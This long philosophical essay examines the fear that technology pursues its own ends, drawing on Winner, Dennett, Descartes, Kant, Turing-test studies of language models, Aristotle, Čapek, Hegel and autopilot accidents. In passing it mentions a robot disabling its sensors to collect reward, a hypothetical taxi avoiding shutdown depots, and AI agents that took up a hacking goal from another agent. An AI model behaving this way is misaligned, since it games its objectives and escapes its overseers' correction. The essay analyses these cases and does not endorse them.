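# The fear that technology will pursue its own ends: philosophical and psychological accounts of losing control

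## What it means for technology to have its own ends

The fear that technology will pursue its own ends is the fear that machines, or technology as a whole, will stop serving the people who make and use them and follow other purposes instead. It has been a common theme of Western literature and political thought since the early nineteenth century. In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) found it in writers as different as Thomas Carlyle, Henry Thoreau and George Orwell, as well as in the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. Winner used "autonomous technology" as a label for all views on which technology is somehow out of human control. He granted that the idea is, at least on the surface, "patently bizarre".

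The idea that technology has its own ends looks bizarre because we ordinarily see technology as an instrument whose purpose is set by its maker or user. Winner divides this ordinary view into three beliefs: people know best what they have made, they have firm control over it, and technology is a neutral means to an end, so the good or harm it does depends on how people use it. These beliefs are close to common sense. Someone who assembled a pump knows how to take it apart, can control it with the handle built into it, and can use it to drain a field or flood one.

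Winner thought the beliefs reasonable but doubted that they still fitted large modern technologies. Technical knowledge is now so specialised that hardly anyone understands more than a small part of the technology around them, as people discover when they have to call a repairer. Weapons systems, freeways and power networks seem to grow by their own momentum, whatever anyone planned for them. Technologies also favour some ends over others. He suggests that nobody would call industrial technologies neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society. These doubts differ in strength. Even if no single person understands the whole, as the doubt about knowledge holds, specialists could still understand every part between them.

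Some writers still defend the instrumental view and now apply it to artificial intelligence. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside, that any randomness in their output stems from their developers' decisions, and that calling them independent agents distracts from the companies and authorities that build and deploy them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this idea that the goal belongs solely to the human operator an old reflex. Which is right depends on what counts as having a goal, which is easy to confuse with the question of control.

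### Having ends and being out of control

Control is people's ability to set what a technology does, to correct it and to stop it. Three cases show that people can lack this control over something that has no ends, and can have it over something that does.

When a car's brakes fail on a steep road, the driver can no longer stop it and can barely correct its course, so the car is out of control in the plainest sense. But the car has no goal of its own. If a fallen tree lies across the road, the car hits it, because no mechanism steers the car around the tree and on to the bottom of the hill.

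If an opponent blocks a chess program's line of attack, the program produces another, and all of them lead towards checkmate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that the best chess computers of his day were already too complex for even their designers to predict by working through the program. An opponent did better to ask which move would be most rational, given the goal of winning. Yet a player who loses to the program every time has not lost control of it, because the player can still start it, change its settings and switch it off in the middle of a game.

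Winner notes that the car can be a working part of social life only after thousands of requirements are met, including manufacture, repair, fuel supply and highways. Suppose a city built around cars has met them all. Its shops, schools and workplaces are now a drive apart, and a mayor who wanted to get rid of the cars would first have to move the shops or lay tramlines. Someone planned each road and someone bought each house, but nobody designed the whole city, and nobody can easily change it. Even so, no machine in the city wants anything, and every car still stops when its driver brakes.

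The city is the hardest of the three cases to classify. Its residents have lost some control, though cities do change over decades, and whether it has an "end" depends on how broadly one defines the word. None of the three cases involves a goal-directed machine that people can no longer correct or stop, which is what current warnings about AI describe.

### Four senses of "own ends"

A technology has its own ends if its behaviour is guided by purposes that no person set or would endorse. People who accept this definition can still mean at least four different things by it, because they disagree about what can have a purpose.

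The most demanding sense is the **subject sense**, in which only a subject can have ends. A subject is a being that thinks, is aware of itself and sets purposes. *AI Narrative Breakdown* uses a similar sense, in which agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. A machine would have to become conscious, as computers do in science fiction, before it could have its own ends. The contrast between such subjects and mere mechanisms owes much to Descartes.

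The **agent sense** counts as an agent anything whose behaviour is reliably steered towards an outcome, whether or not it is conscious. The classic statement is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which calls behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. This does not make every machine purposeful. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's movement tends towards no particular final state. A gun serves the shooter's purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo differs from both because signals from the target act on it as it runs. Any gap between its heading and the target's position produces a correction that shrinks the gap, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this negative feedback, and the paper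 calls machines of this kind "intrinsically purposeful".

Intrinsic purpose is still not quite an end of the torpedo's own, because a navy chose the goal that operates inside the mechanism. The instrumental view is strongest on this question of where goals come from, but an example in *Math for AI safety* challenges it. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and according to *Math for AI safety*, another AI agent supplied that goal, not a human. A defender of the instrumental view can answer, as *AI Narrative Breakdown* does, that short of an artificial general intelligence, what AI systems do is primarily the result of design decisions, including random factors and errors. This answer keeps the responsibility with people, which may be what the view's defenders care about most, but it does not show that a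 person set the goal, since nobody chooses a goal that results from an error.

*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) notes that it remains disputed whether agency requires consciousness. Some authors therefore prefer the adjective "agentic", which allows for degrees. The paper uses "autonomy" in the engineering sense of functioning without outside intervention. In Kant's moral philosophy, the word means the capacity of the will to follow laws that it gives itself. An automatic lift is autonomous only in the engineering sense, but arguments about "autonomous" machines often shift from one sense to the other.

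In the **system sense**, the ends belong to a whole arrangement of people, devices and organisations that moves in a direction nobody chose, rather than to any single machine or mind. The car city is a small example. A much larger one is what the French thinker Jacques Ellul called technique, the totality of rational methods aimed at efficiency, which he claimed obeys its own laws. A system needs more than a direction to have an end, since a river has a direction but no purpose. Attempts to change the system's course would also have to meet resistance that brings it back. This happens when drivers, shopkeepers and garage owners who have arranged their lives around cars all oppose a plan to remove cars from the city. These people have purposes of their own, but none of them need be trying to keep the city dependent on cars.

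In the last sense, the **observer sense**, purposes exist only in an observer's interpretation. Dennett's chess computer fits this sense as much as the agent sense, since he held that a thing is an "Intentional system" only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. The opponent predicts the computer's move by ascribing information and goals to it and working out the most reasonable move. The calculation is the same whether or not the computer really has beliefs and desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the strategy as purely practical, with no implication about what the system is like, and warns that people's attributions can come from their own habits of interpretation. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), by contrast, argues that needing goals and beliefs to explain a system is at least good evidence that the system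 really has them.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue most strongly for the observer sense. They examine a formal definition by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a decision D is goal-directed towards a utility function U, which scores outcomes, to the extent that the hypothesis "D is optimising U" predicts the probabilities of the choices made. A mouse that wanders through a maze at random gets the minimum score for goal-directedness, and a mouse that always takes the uniquely best step towards the cheese gets the maximum. But it is hard to tell whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. More generally, it is hard to tell whether a creature is directed at a state described by the propositions {p₁, …, pₙ} or at the same state with one further condition, {p₁, …, pₙ₊₁}. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that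 goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

Their puzzle is real, but it applies to mice and people as much as to machines, so it gives no special reason to deny that machines have goals. The observer's description still matters, since a chess computer can checkmate a player who refuses to ascribe goals to it. Ascribing goals to a thing is worth more when it consistently helps predict what the thing will do than when it merely comes naturally to the observer, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing these cases.

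### Four ways of losing control

The word "control" also needs clarifying. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay comparing several traditions of writing about technology, finds that people who call for human control often have quite different failures in mind, four of which recur.

**Defiance** is when people order a machine to stop or change course and it carries on. This doesn't by itself distinguish a rebellion from a breakdown, since a car with failed brakes also carries on when the driver presses the pedal. But if people then block the machine's path and it changes its behaviour to get round the block, it has a goal in the agent sense, whatever else it may lack.

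In **dependence**, the off switch still works, but people rely on the technology so heavily that they could not bear the consequences of using the switch. The essay gives software bugs as a small everyday example. Users adjust their habits to a bug until they forget that it was ever a mistake, and from then on they are doing what the software requires. Winner calls the general pattern reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the available means.

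Winner uses **drift** to describe what happens when many technologies, each developed with a narrow range of considerations in mind, interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. He stresses that people remain users and controllers throughout. No one is in charge of the combined result, even though each technology has someone in charge of it. Drift and dependence often occur together, as in the car city, but they are different complaints, because drift concerns how people arrived somewhere they did not choose and dependence concerns why they cannot leave.

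The last is the **badly specified order**, where the machine does what it was told but the order itself was wrong. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who co-wrote the 1943 paper, made this his central warning. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* cites the story he used, Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to do his chores and cannot make it stop. The essay's modern example is a robot that is rewarded for finishing its work and disables its own sensors so that they no longer detect any work left to do. Here control fails when the goal is set, before anyone tries to correct or stop the machine.

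The worries about defiance and badly specified orders apply only to machines with something like a goal, while dependence and drift can occur without one. A proof that no machine can have a mind would therefore not remove the worries about dependence and drift. This is one reason why arguments about machine consciousness settle less than people on either side tend to expect.

### Whose control

All four descriptions refer to "people". In *Are We Losing Control?*, the software engineer Edward Lee asks who these people are by considering candidates for the "we" in his title. He rules out humanity because the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything is absurd. It might be the engineers of Silicon Valley, the investors on Wall Street or the politicians, but these groups have different interests, and few outsiders would feel safe if they heard that one of the groups was in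 charge.

A technology that is out of one person's control may be under someone else's. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* retells a story about Jessica, a teenager who has an old hand-me-down laptop and can't afford security software. Through a run of bad luck, the laptop ends up under someone else's control, recording her through its camera, microphone and keyboard. Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms industry whom Winner quotes, thought that loss of control was always like this, and that men may be captives, "but only of other men". In his view, talk of runaway weapons shields the people who run the weapons programmes. Winner conceded that such criticisms make a great deal of sense and that his own approach was one-sided. Melman's point works best when someone made the decision, as with a weapons budget, and less well for the car city, where none of the planners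 or buyers decided on the overall result.

Lee argues that people aren't losing control of technology, because they never had it. He says engineers are more like agents of mutation in a Darwinian process than designers, and that their tools and users shape the outcome more than their decisions do. He compares steering technology to driving a car while the road map changes at every turn, but he thinks people can still nudge the process, as they can nudge a supertanker onto a new course. His argument therefore rules out full top-down control but leaves people a limited ability to correct technology.

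Winner's answer also shows how much people's reactions depend on their expectations. He remarks that news that something is out of control interests people only if they thought it ought to be in control. Western culture, he writes, has long believed that its survival and progress depend on manipulating the material world, while other peoples have lived and prospered in the belief that a harmony in nature would provide for them. He names no such people, so this is more a reminder than a finding. His evidence from inside the West is better. Solon of Athens warned in a poem that all action is dangerous and that nobody can tell how a thing will end once it has begun, and the Stoics taught that many things are beyond human power. A reader who agreed with Solon would see a technology's unforeseen results as another example of how action usually goes, and only someone who held the three beliefs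 of the instrumental view would be surprised by them.

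## Descartes on thinking subjects and machines without purposes

Much of the philosophical support for the belief that a technology's purpose always comes from its maker or user dates from the seventeenth century. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes described a world in which minds think and everything else, from the stars to the human heart, is matter that moves as other matter pushes it. Anyone who accepts this division can quickly argue that machines must lack purposes, although Descartes did not set out to prove this and was not writing about runaway technology. Versions of the argument still appear in writing about AI.

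### Thinking things and extended things

Descartes recognised two kinds of created substance. Thinking substance understands, doubts and wills, and takes up no space. Extended substance takes up space and has size, shape and motion, but does not think. In *Postnatural Intelligence*, an essay in First Things, David Lloyd Dusenbury calls the two "intelligence" and "bulk" and explains that, on Descartes's view, whatever does not think can only be organised bulk, that is, a machine.

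In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method*, Descartes tries to show how much matter can do without a mind. He says that blood enters the heart in drops, which expand in the heart's heat. The expanding blood shuts the valves it came in through and pushes open the valves that lead out. The blood cools as it leaves, and the heart contracts. The first valves then reopen and let in the next drops. He says this motion follows from the arrangement of the organs as necessarily as a clock's motion follows from its weights and wheels. He was wrong about the heat, since the heart is a muscle that pumps by contracting, but scientists still explain the heartbeat mechanically, without appealing to a purpose. He explained sleep, memory and the movement of the limbs in the same way, and noted that severed heads go on moving for a while and bite the earth.

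Descartes thought that animals were entirely machines. He argued that if someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape, nobody could tell it from a real ape. Magpies and parrots can utter words, he wrote, but they never show that they understand them, whereas people born deaf and mute invent signs of their own. He did not think animals had minds just because some outdo people at particular tasks, since a clock keeps time better than people do and has no mind. First Things retells a story, which first appeared in 1699, that he built a mechanical girl to prove that animals are machines.

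Descartes made the human soul an exception, partly for religious reasons. He wrote that, after the denial of God, no error leads weak minds further astray than believing that animals have souls like ours, because it implies that people have no more to hope for or fear after death than flies and ants do. He argued that the rational soul cannot come from matter, so God must create it separately. It must also be joined to the body more closely than a pilot is to a ship for a person to have feelings and appetites.

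### Two tests for a machine in human shape

A machine built to look and act like a person is a harder case than the mechanical ape, and Descartes offered two tests for it.

One of Descartes's tests for telling a machine from a human concerns language. He could imagine a machine that utters words, even words that fit what happens to it. It might ask what you want when you touch it in one place and cry out that you have hurt it when you touch it in another. But he could not imagine a machine that arranges words in varied ways to answer whatever anyone says in its presence, as even the dullest people can.

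The other test concerns all-round competence. Descartes calls reason a "universal instrument" that people can use in any situation, whereas a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action. A machine might do several things better than any person, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its organs and not from knowledge.

Descartes concluded that a machine with enough variety to cope with all the events of life is "morally impossible", which in his day meant impossible for all practical purposes. Better engineering could refute this claim. But it could not directly refute his further claim that matter cannot think, however it is arranged, because a sceptic can always say that the new machine does the task without thinking.

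### Masters and possessors of nature

In Part VI, Descartes explains why he published his ideas on physics. He had held back a treatise after people whose authority he respected condemned an opinion of Galileo's, but he decided to speak because he thought his physics could be useful. He wanted to replace the speculative philosophy of the schools with a practical one. He thought that if people knew the force and action of fire, water, air and the stars as distinctly as artisans know their crafts, they could put them to use in the same way and so become "as it were" the masters and possessors of nature.

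Descartes' French has *comme* ("like" or "as it were"), which John Veitch's English translation leaves out and The New Atlantis' *Masters and Possessors of Nature* translates as "like". The word probably matters, because people who are *like* owners can use nature freely without having made it, and Descartes believed that God made it.

Descartes's aims were mild. He hoped for countless devices that would let people enjoy the fruits of the earth without toil, and above all for better health, with relief from many illnesses and perhaps even from the infirmities of age. The journal The New Atlantis credits Francis Bacon with the idea of conquering nature to improve human life, and Descartes with seeing that medicine would be the ultimate means of doing so.

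Descartes's division between minds and matter makes the project of mastering nature look harmless. If a river has no purposes, using it to turn a mill doesn't override any. The same is true of an ox, if the ox is a machine. Within Descartes's picture it is hard to see who or what could object to this mastery, though Heidegger later attacked the whole ideal.

### The argument about purposes

These passages together support an argument that Descartes does not state himself:

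1. Only things that think have purposes.
2. Machines are nothing but matter in motion, and matter does not think.
3. So a machine has no purposes of its own, and any purpose it serves is someone else's.

Descartes comes closest to stating this in the *Meditations*, published four years later. He observes there that a badly made clock that tells the wrong time obeys the laws of nature just as exactly as an accurate one. It is "wrong" only in relation to what the clockmaker wanted. The clock's purpose is therefore a fact about the clockmaker, and taking the clock apart would not reveal it.

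On this view, someone who fears that a machine will pursue its own ends is making a category error, because they credit it with a property that things of its kind cannot have. Machines can still be dangerous, but only in the way that a landslide is, or a weapon in someone else's hands, so a Cartesian who feared a machine would check it for faults and then look for the person responsible for it.

But the same picture also explains why the idea is so threatening. People can master nature without a struggle over aims as long as nothing in nature has aims that could conflict with theirs. A machine with its own ends would be a possession that its owners had to bargain with or defeat, as they do with other people. Descartes's division rules this out, so if the danger is real, he drew the line between owners and owned in the wrong place, which would be alarming even if this particular machine turned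 out to be friendly.

Amigud (2024), in *The Age of the Intelligent Machine*, gives a modern version of the argument. He calls AI the closest approximation so far to Descartes's "thinking thing", or at least to an imitation of one. Yet he argues that technology will always remain a proxy for human interests, because every machine has an inventor, an owner and a goal that someone had in mind. He also complains that warnings about rogue AI rarely explain how a machine would acquire life goals, or why it would imitate Machiavelli's Prince rather than Winnie-the-Pooh.

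This is a fair challenge to anyone who just assumes that machines will crave power. It shows that critics of machines have not said which goal a machine would have or why, not that a machine could have no goal. The point about inventors concerns where a goal came from, which doesn't necessarily settle whose goal it is now. People get many of their aims from parents and teachers, and we don't usually conclude that the aims still belong to those parents and teachers.

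### La Mettrie's thinking machines and Turing's universal one

In *Man a Machine* (1747), the French physician Julien de La Mettrie claimed that humans are machines. As First Things recounts, he saw no contradiction in being a machine and feeling, and he called for "a new Prometheus" to build a mechanical "Talker". If he was right, being a machine does not rule out having purposes, because people plainly have them. This doesn't show that pumps and clocks have purposes, so the question has to be considered for each particular machine.

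Descartes himself gave critics of his dualism an argument. In Part VI of the *Discourse on the Method*, he says that the mind depends so closely on the condition of the bodily organs that anyone who wants to make people wiser should look to medicine. A defender can reply that the mind depends on the body as a violinist depends on the condition of the violin. That reply is consistent, but it leaves the mind with less to do each time physiology explains something more.

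In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that can carry out any other machine's computation, given a description of that machine. This answers the claim that each action needs its own arrangement of organs, because only the instructions have to change. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) argues that Turing understood imitation as a mathematical concept, largely continuous with this earlier work. According to the paper, he proposed his famous 1950 test in response to critics, and made it a test of conversation partly as a concession to them.

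Turing's test starts from a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and the man pretends to be the woman. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play, as quoted in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025). The often-cited standard, in which interrogators have five minutes and identify the machine no more than 70% of the time, comes from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*. Turing had turned Descartes's language test into one that people could run and score. In 1951, he spoke of machines eventually taking control.

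### Language models take the test

The best-known modern run of the Turing test is Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026; preprint 2025). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human "witness". The interrogator had a split screen, with a human on one side and an AI system on the other, and up to five minutes to decide which was which. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each.

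The systems were three large language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether the interrogators were paying attention. A minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. A longer "persona" prompt also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, so guessing would produce a win rate of 50%. A further experiment ran for fifteen minutes, with 205 new participants and 396 games. It used GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available.

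| Witness | Win rate, five minutes | Win rate, fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% | – |

GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the actual humans when it was given the persona prompt, but usually lost without it. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the result, since every AI system needs some instructions and a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. But they admit it is significant that the models could not easily work out for themselves what would seem human.

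Later work partly supports them. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and predicted that judges would identify it. The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The clue judges used most was colloquial Finnish, which they took as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in only 2. The sample of 36 verdicts is too small to rule out that judges do somewhat better than chance.

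Wellyanto and colleagues gave a model a harder task: impersonating one of the paper's authors to people who knew that author. The judges chose the model over the author's own friends in 7 of 10 rounds, but chose the real author over the model in 13 of 20. Neither figure differs reliably from chance. Speech appears to be harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time, although this task differs from Turing's three-party game.

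### What passing shows about purposes

The text results count heavily against Descartes's engineering claim. Physical machines now arrange words in varied ways and answer what people say to them, well enough that most interrogators in these games could not pick out the human. A defender can reply that Descartes asked for sensible answers to *everything* said in the machine's presence, and this reply has some support. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, although few of them tried this and those who did may just have been better at the game. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test on rock climbing in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

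The experiments cannot settle whether matter can think, because a Cartesian who meets a fluent machine can either accept that it thinks or decide that fluent speech was never good evidence of thought. The second response is a problem for Descartes, because speech was also his evidence that every human being, however dull, has a mind.

Passing shows even less about whether a machine has purposes of its own. The researchers supplied the goal in Jones and Bergen's study, where the prompt contains the words "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." In the Finnish experiment, the model chose the means by writing its own role prompt, with advice to hesitate, forget details and claim to be human if asked, but Segersven and Henttonen had still set the task. Dusenbury suggests in First Things that people will know they have built a real Talker when they can no longer trust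 it. The models in these games did deceive people, but the researchers had instructed them to.

ELIZA's score also shows that a machine can sometimes pass for human without pursuing any goal. ELIZA follows rules for turning a person's words into replies, yet it won 23% of its five-minute games, partly because some interrogators thought an AI would never be so rude. A target-seeking torpedo does steer towards a goal, but it would lose every game. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits people's expectations of a human, and that it is at best indirect evidence of intelligence.

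The remaining premise, that only thinking things have purposes, is difficult to reconcile with Descartes's account of animals. On his account a wolf is a machine, yet it follows a sheep that swerves and looks for a gap when a fence blocks its way, and no person set its course. Descartes could say that God designed the mechanism, so the purpose is still "someone else's" and not the wolf's. That answer doesn't help the shepherd, who still has to work out where the wolf will go next even if he agrees that it is only matter in motion.

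A Cartesian can defend the premise that machines have no purposes by reserving the word "purpose" for conscious aims. The argument then succeeds for the subject sense of "own ends" but doesn't address the agent sense, which is the one that matters in practice. Dennett rejects the premise because he attributes purposes to any system whose behavior we can successfully predict by treating it as having them.

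### Autonomy as law and autonomy as motion

Immanuel Kant held that autonomy requires not only thought but also a will that gives itself its own law. The opposite is heteronomy, in which the will takes its rule from outside itself, and Kant counted even a person's own desires as outside the will. Someone who keeps promises only to protect their reputation has a reason to do so only as long as that reputation is worth protecting. They would be acting autonomously if they kept promises because reason requires it of everyone, since they would then be following a law given by their own reason.

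Chiodo (2021), in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, recalls Kant's example of something that lacks autonomy, a turnspit, which is a device for roasting meat that keeps turning by itself once wound up. Kant thought it would make no difference if ideas drove the movement instead of weights. A being driven only by thoughts, each caused by the one before, would be a spiritual automaton with no more freedom than a turnspit, and nobody could justly blame it for anything. So a machine could have thoughts, and even conscious aims, without being autonomous in this sense. Kant knew that human autonomy faces the same threat.

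Chiodo turns to Greek to examine how a word as demanding as "autonomy" came to describe cars. "Autonomy" joins *autos*, self, to *nomos*, law, whereas "automation" goes back to a verb that means to act of oneself, offhand or at random. "Automotive" meant only that a vehicle moves itself, but "autonomous vehicle" seems to mean that it gives itself a law. She explains the change by arguing that autonomy brings blame, so people hand their decisions to machines to have a scapegoat, and meanwhile behave more like automata themselves.

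That may be part of the reason, but Chiodo's examples of people giving up their judgement are two anecdotes from university life, so the motive is still a conjecture. Engineers may simply have wanted a word for driving without a driver and used the closest existing one. Chiodo herself notes that European expert groups seem to prefer "automated".

The obvious objection to borrowing the word "autonomous" for machines is that a machine can operate unattended without giving itself a law. A driverless taxi takes its destination from the passenger, its speed limits from the legislature and its priorities from the company that built it. If a road is closed, it works out another route, which is a choice of means. It never considers whether it ought to carry passengers at all. In Kant's terms it is heteronomous, however long it runs without help.

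The objection is right about the word "autonomy", but it offers limited comfort. Suppose a fault in its training leads the taxi to avoid every depot where technicians could switch it off. It still has not given itself a law, as Kantian autonomy requires, because it has not reflected on any principle or endorsed one. But it now has an end that no person set or would endorse, and people have lost some of their control over it, which is what the fear is about.

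Winner saw a further irony in the phrase "autonomous technology" because it reverses the expected relation between subject and object. In Descartes's picture, people set purposes for things. To call technology autonomous is to say that no outside law governs it, and the outside law that ought to govern it is presumably human will. The phrase therefore also implies that people's will no longer governs what they have made.

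This can happen without the machine becoming a subject. In one of Chiodo's anecdotes, Google displayed the wrong university next to her name. She repeatedly reported the error through an online form, with links to official pages as proof, and each time received the same refusal from a no-reply address. Google showed the right university only after she traced the mistake to an outdated page on a former publisher's website and asked a person there to change it.

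## The machine as servant and the master who depends on it

Descartes hoped for devices that would let people enjoy the fruits of the earth without toil. Wealthy households in the ancient world had already lived that way, because slaves did the work. When people imagined machines that act by themselves, they often imagined them doing the slaves' work. This comparison raises the worries that the servant will rebel and that the master will forget how to manage without it.

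### Living tools and slave revolts

In *Politics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle compared slaves to tools. He wrote that a ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the look-out man, and that a slave is a living possession who belongs wholly to the owner. He then imagined tools that work without anyone to handle them, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", like the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which entered the assembly of the gods by themselves. If a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre with no hand to guide them, he argued, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

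A tool of this kind would take over the slave's work, and its owner would expect it to obey as a slave does. Aristotle thought that a "natural" slave has no separate interests that could interfere with obedience. He held that such a slave can follow reason but does not possess it, and is like a living but detached part of the master's body. But he conceded that some people are slaves only by law and force, and these slaves are tools that do not share their master's interests.

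A lifeless tool such as a rudder can only break, so when it stops responding, the pilot looks for the damaged part. But a look-out man who stops responding may have joined a mutiny. Someone who thinks of a machine as a servant will easily see its failures as mutiny and start to wonder what it wants.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) is the classic example, and it introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial people, made from a substitute for living matter rather than metal, and a factory sells them as cheap workers. The general manager, Domin, promises that they will produce so much that nobody will have to work. One of his colleagues secretly alters some of the robots to make them more like humans, and a revolt follows. A robot named Radius says that he wants no master and would rather be a master of people. The robots kill everyone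 except Alquist, the builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

The factory in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* makes what Aristotle imagined, a shuttle that weaves by itself, and then turns it back into a slave. The play is convincing as a story about oppressed workers, but its plot depends on robots with grievances, so it gives little reason to expect looms to revolt. It also raises the worry that people could lose control of production even if machines wanted nothing. While the robots besiege the factory, its commercial director, Busman, remarks that production was never really controlled by the managers but by demand, because the whole world wanted robots.

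### How the master comes to depend on the servant

The best-known argument that mastery undermines itself is G. W. F. Hegel's account of lordship and bondage in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). It begins with the claim that people can be sure of themselves as free subjects only if other subjects acknowledge them as free. Hegel called this acknowledgement recognition. It has to be mutual, because it is worth little when it comes from someone one regards as a mere thing.

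When two people meet who do not yet recognise each other, each looks to the other like an ordinary object. Each wants to prove that they are more than an object, and can do so by showing that they are not tied to staying alive. So they fight, each risking their own life and trying to take the other's. But a death would defeat the purpose, since the dead cannot recognise anybody.

The fight therefore has a lasting result only if one of them gives in to stay alive. That one becomes the servant, and the other becomes the master. The servant now stands between the master and the material world, ploughing, cooking and struggling with things that resist, while the master only enjoys the results.

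The master's victory is hollow because he wanted recognition from an independent person and has made the only available person dependent on him. The servant, unlike the master, feared for his whole existence in the fight, and that fear shook everything that had seemed fixed in him. Service then teaches him to put off his own wants. The master's satisfaction ends with the meal, but the servant's work, which Hegel calls "desire restrained and checked", leaves behind an object that lasts. The servant sees his own thought in the thing he has shaped and discovers that he has a "mind of his own". Hegel insisted that this takes both fear and work, since someone who works after only a slight fright becomes stubborn, or clever only within a narrow range.

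In the reversal, the servant moves towards true independence, while the master's position depends on someone he looks down on. Nobody overthrows anybody in the passage, though people often retell it as a revolution. The master could go on giving orders, and the servant's new independence lies in how he understands himself.

Hardly any of Hegel's account of the master and servant applies to machines. A power loom has not risked its life in a fight and lost. It does not fear death, put off its wants, or recognize itself in the cloth it makes. Neither the loom nor the mill owner seeks recognition from the other. Someone who longs for a chatbot's approval while regarding it as a mere thing is a little like the master, but nothing in this case corresponds to the servant finding freedom.

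The master's dependence remains, because he can lose touch with the work whether or not the servant is conscious. Aristotle had described the same arrangement without alarm. He wrote that the master needs to know only how to give the orders, while the slave must know how to carry them out, and that those who can afford it leave even the orders to a steward and take up philosophy or politics. After twenty years of this, a master may be unable to cook his own dinner when the slave falls ill, even if the slave has never discovered a mind of his own.

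Machines can make this dependence worse in one respect. A human servant keeps the skill the master loses, but when a machine takes over the work, the skill may pass to a few engineers or die out.

### Pilots who rely on the autopilot

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh takes up this part of Hegel in *The tragedy of the master* (2015). In response to warnings that robots will enslave people, he argues that the main problem is that people remain masters. He thinks automation threatens to make these masters vulnerable and alienated, and even to automate them. He counts an activity as work only if it mixes one's labour with nature. By this definition, supervising a machine isn't work, but repairing it is, because repair takes practical know-how. A surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot also stays closer to the task than one who leaves the whole operation to a machine.

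*The Art of Living with NZT and ICT* (2017), a sympathetic reply to one of Coeckelbergh's papers, agreed that the link between vulnerability and technology is central to Hegel's story. But it found his argument empirically underdeveloped and recommended case studies. It used a novel and its film version as its own case. Airline pilots are a better test of the argument, because they have relied on automation for decades and investigators study their failures closely.

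In *The Glass Cage*, the American writer Nicholas Carr describes two crashes from 2009. In February, a Bombardier Q400 was approaching Buffalo when its control column began to shake, a warning that the plane was losing lift. The autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, and left the captain in control. He should have pushed the column forward to lower the nose and regain speed, but he pulled it back, even as the stall-avoidance system pushed it forward. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

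A few months later, ice clogged the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot again disengaged, and a pilot again pulled back and kept pulling while the stall warnings sounded. The jet climbed, lost speed and fell into the ocean, killing everyone on board. French investigators described "a total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

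Carr's explanation is close to Coeckelbergh's. Pilots who mostly watch instruments lose the practice and alertness that flying requires, and then need both in an emergency. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Coeckelbergh cites. Designers automate the routine parts of a job, so the operator gets little practice but still has to take over when something unusual happens. Operators can also stop paying attention. In 1995 the navigation computer of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* went wrong because of a damaged antenna. The crew kept trusting it for more than thirty hours, despite clear signs of failure, until the ship ran aground.

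These cases fit the idea of dependence well. In both cockpits the autopilot switched itself off and left control to pilots who could not cope without it, which is the opposite of a revolt. Over Buffalo, the automatic system was pushing the right way when the captain overrode it, so a rule that humans always have final authority would not have saved the plane.

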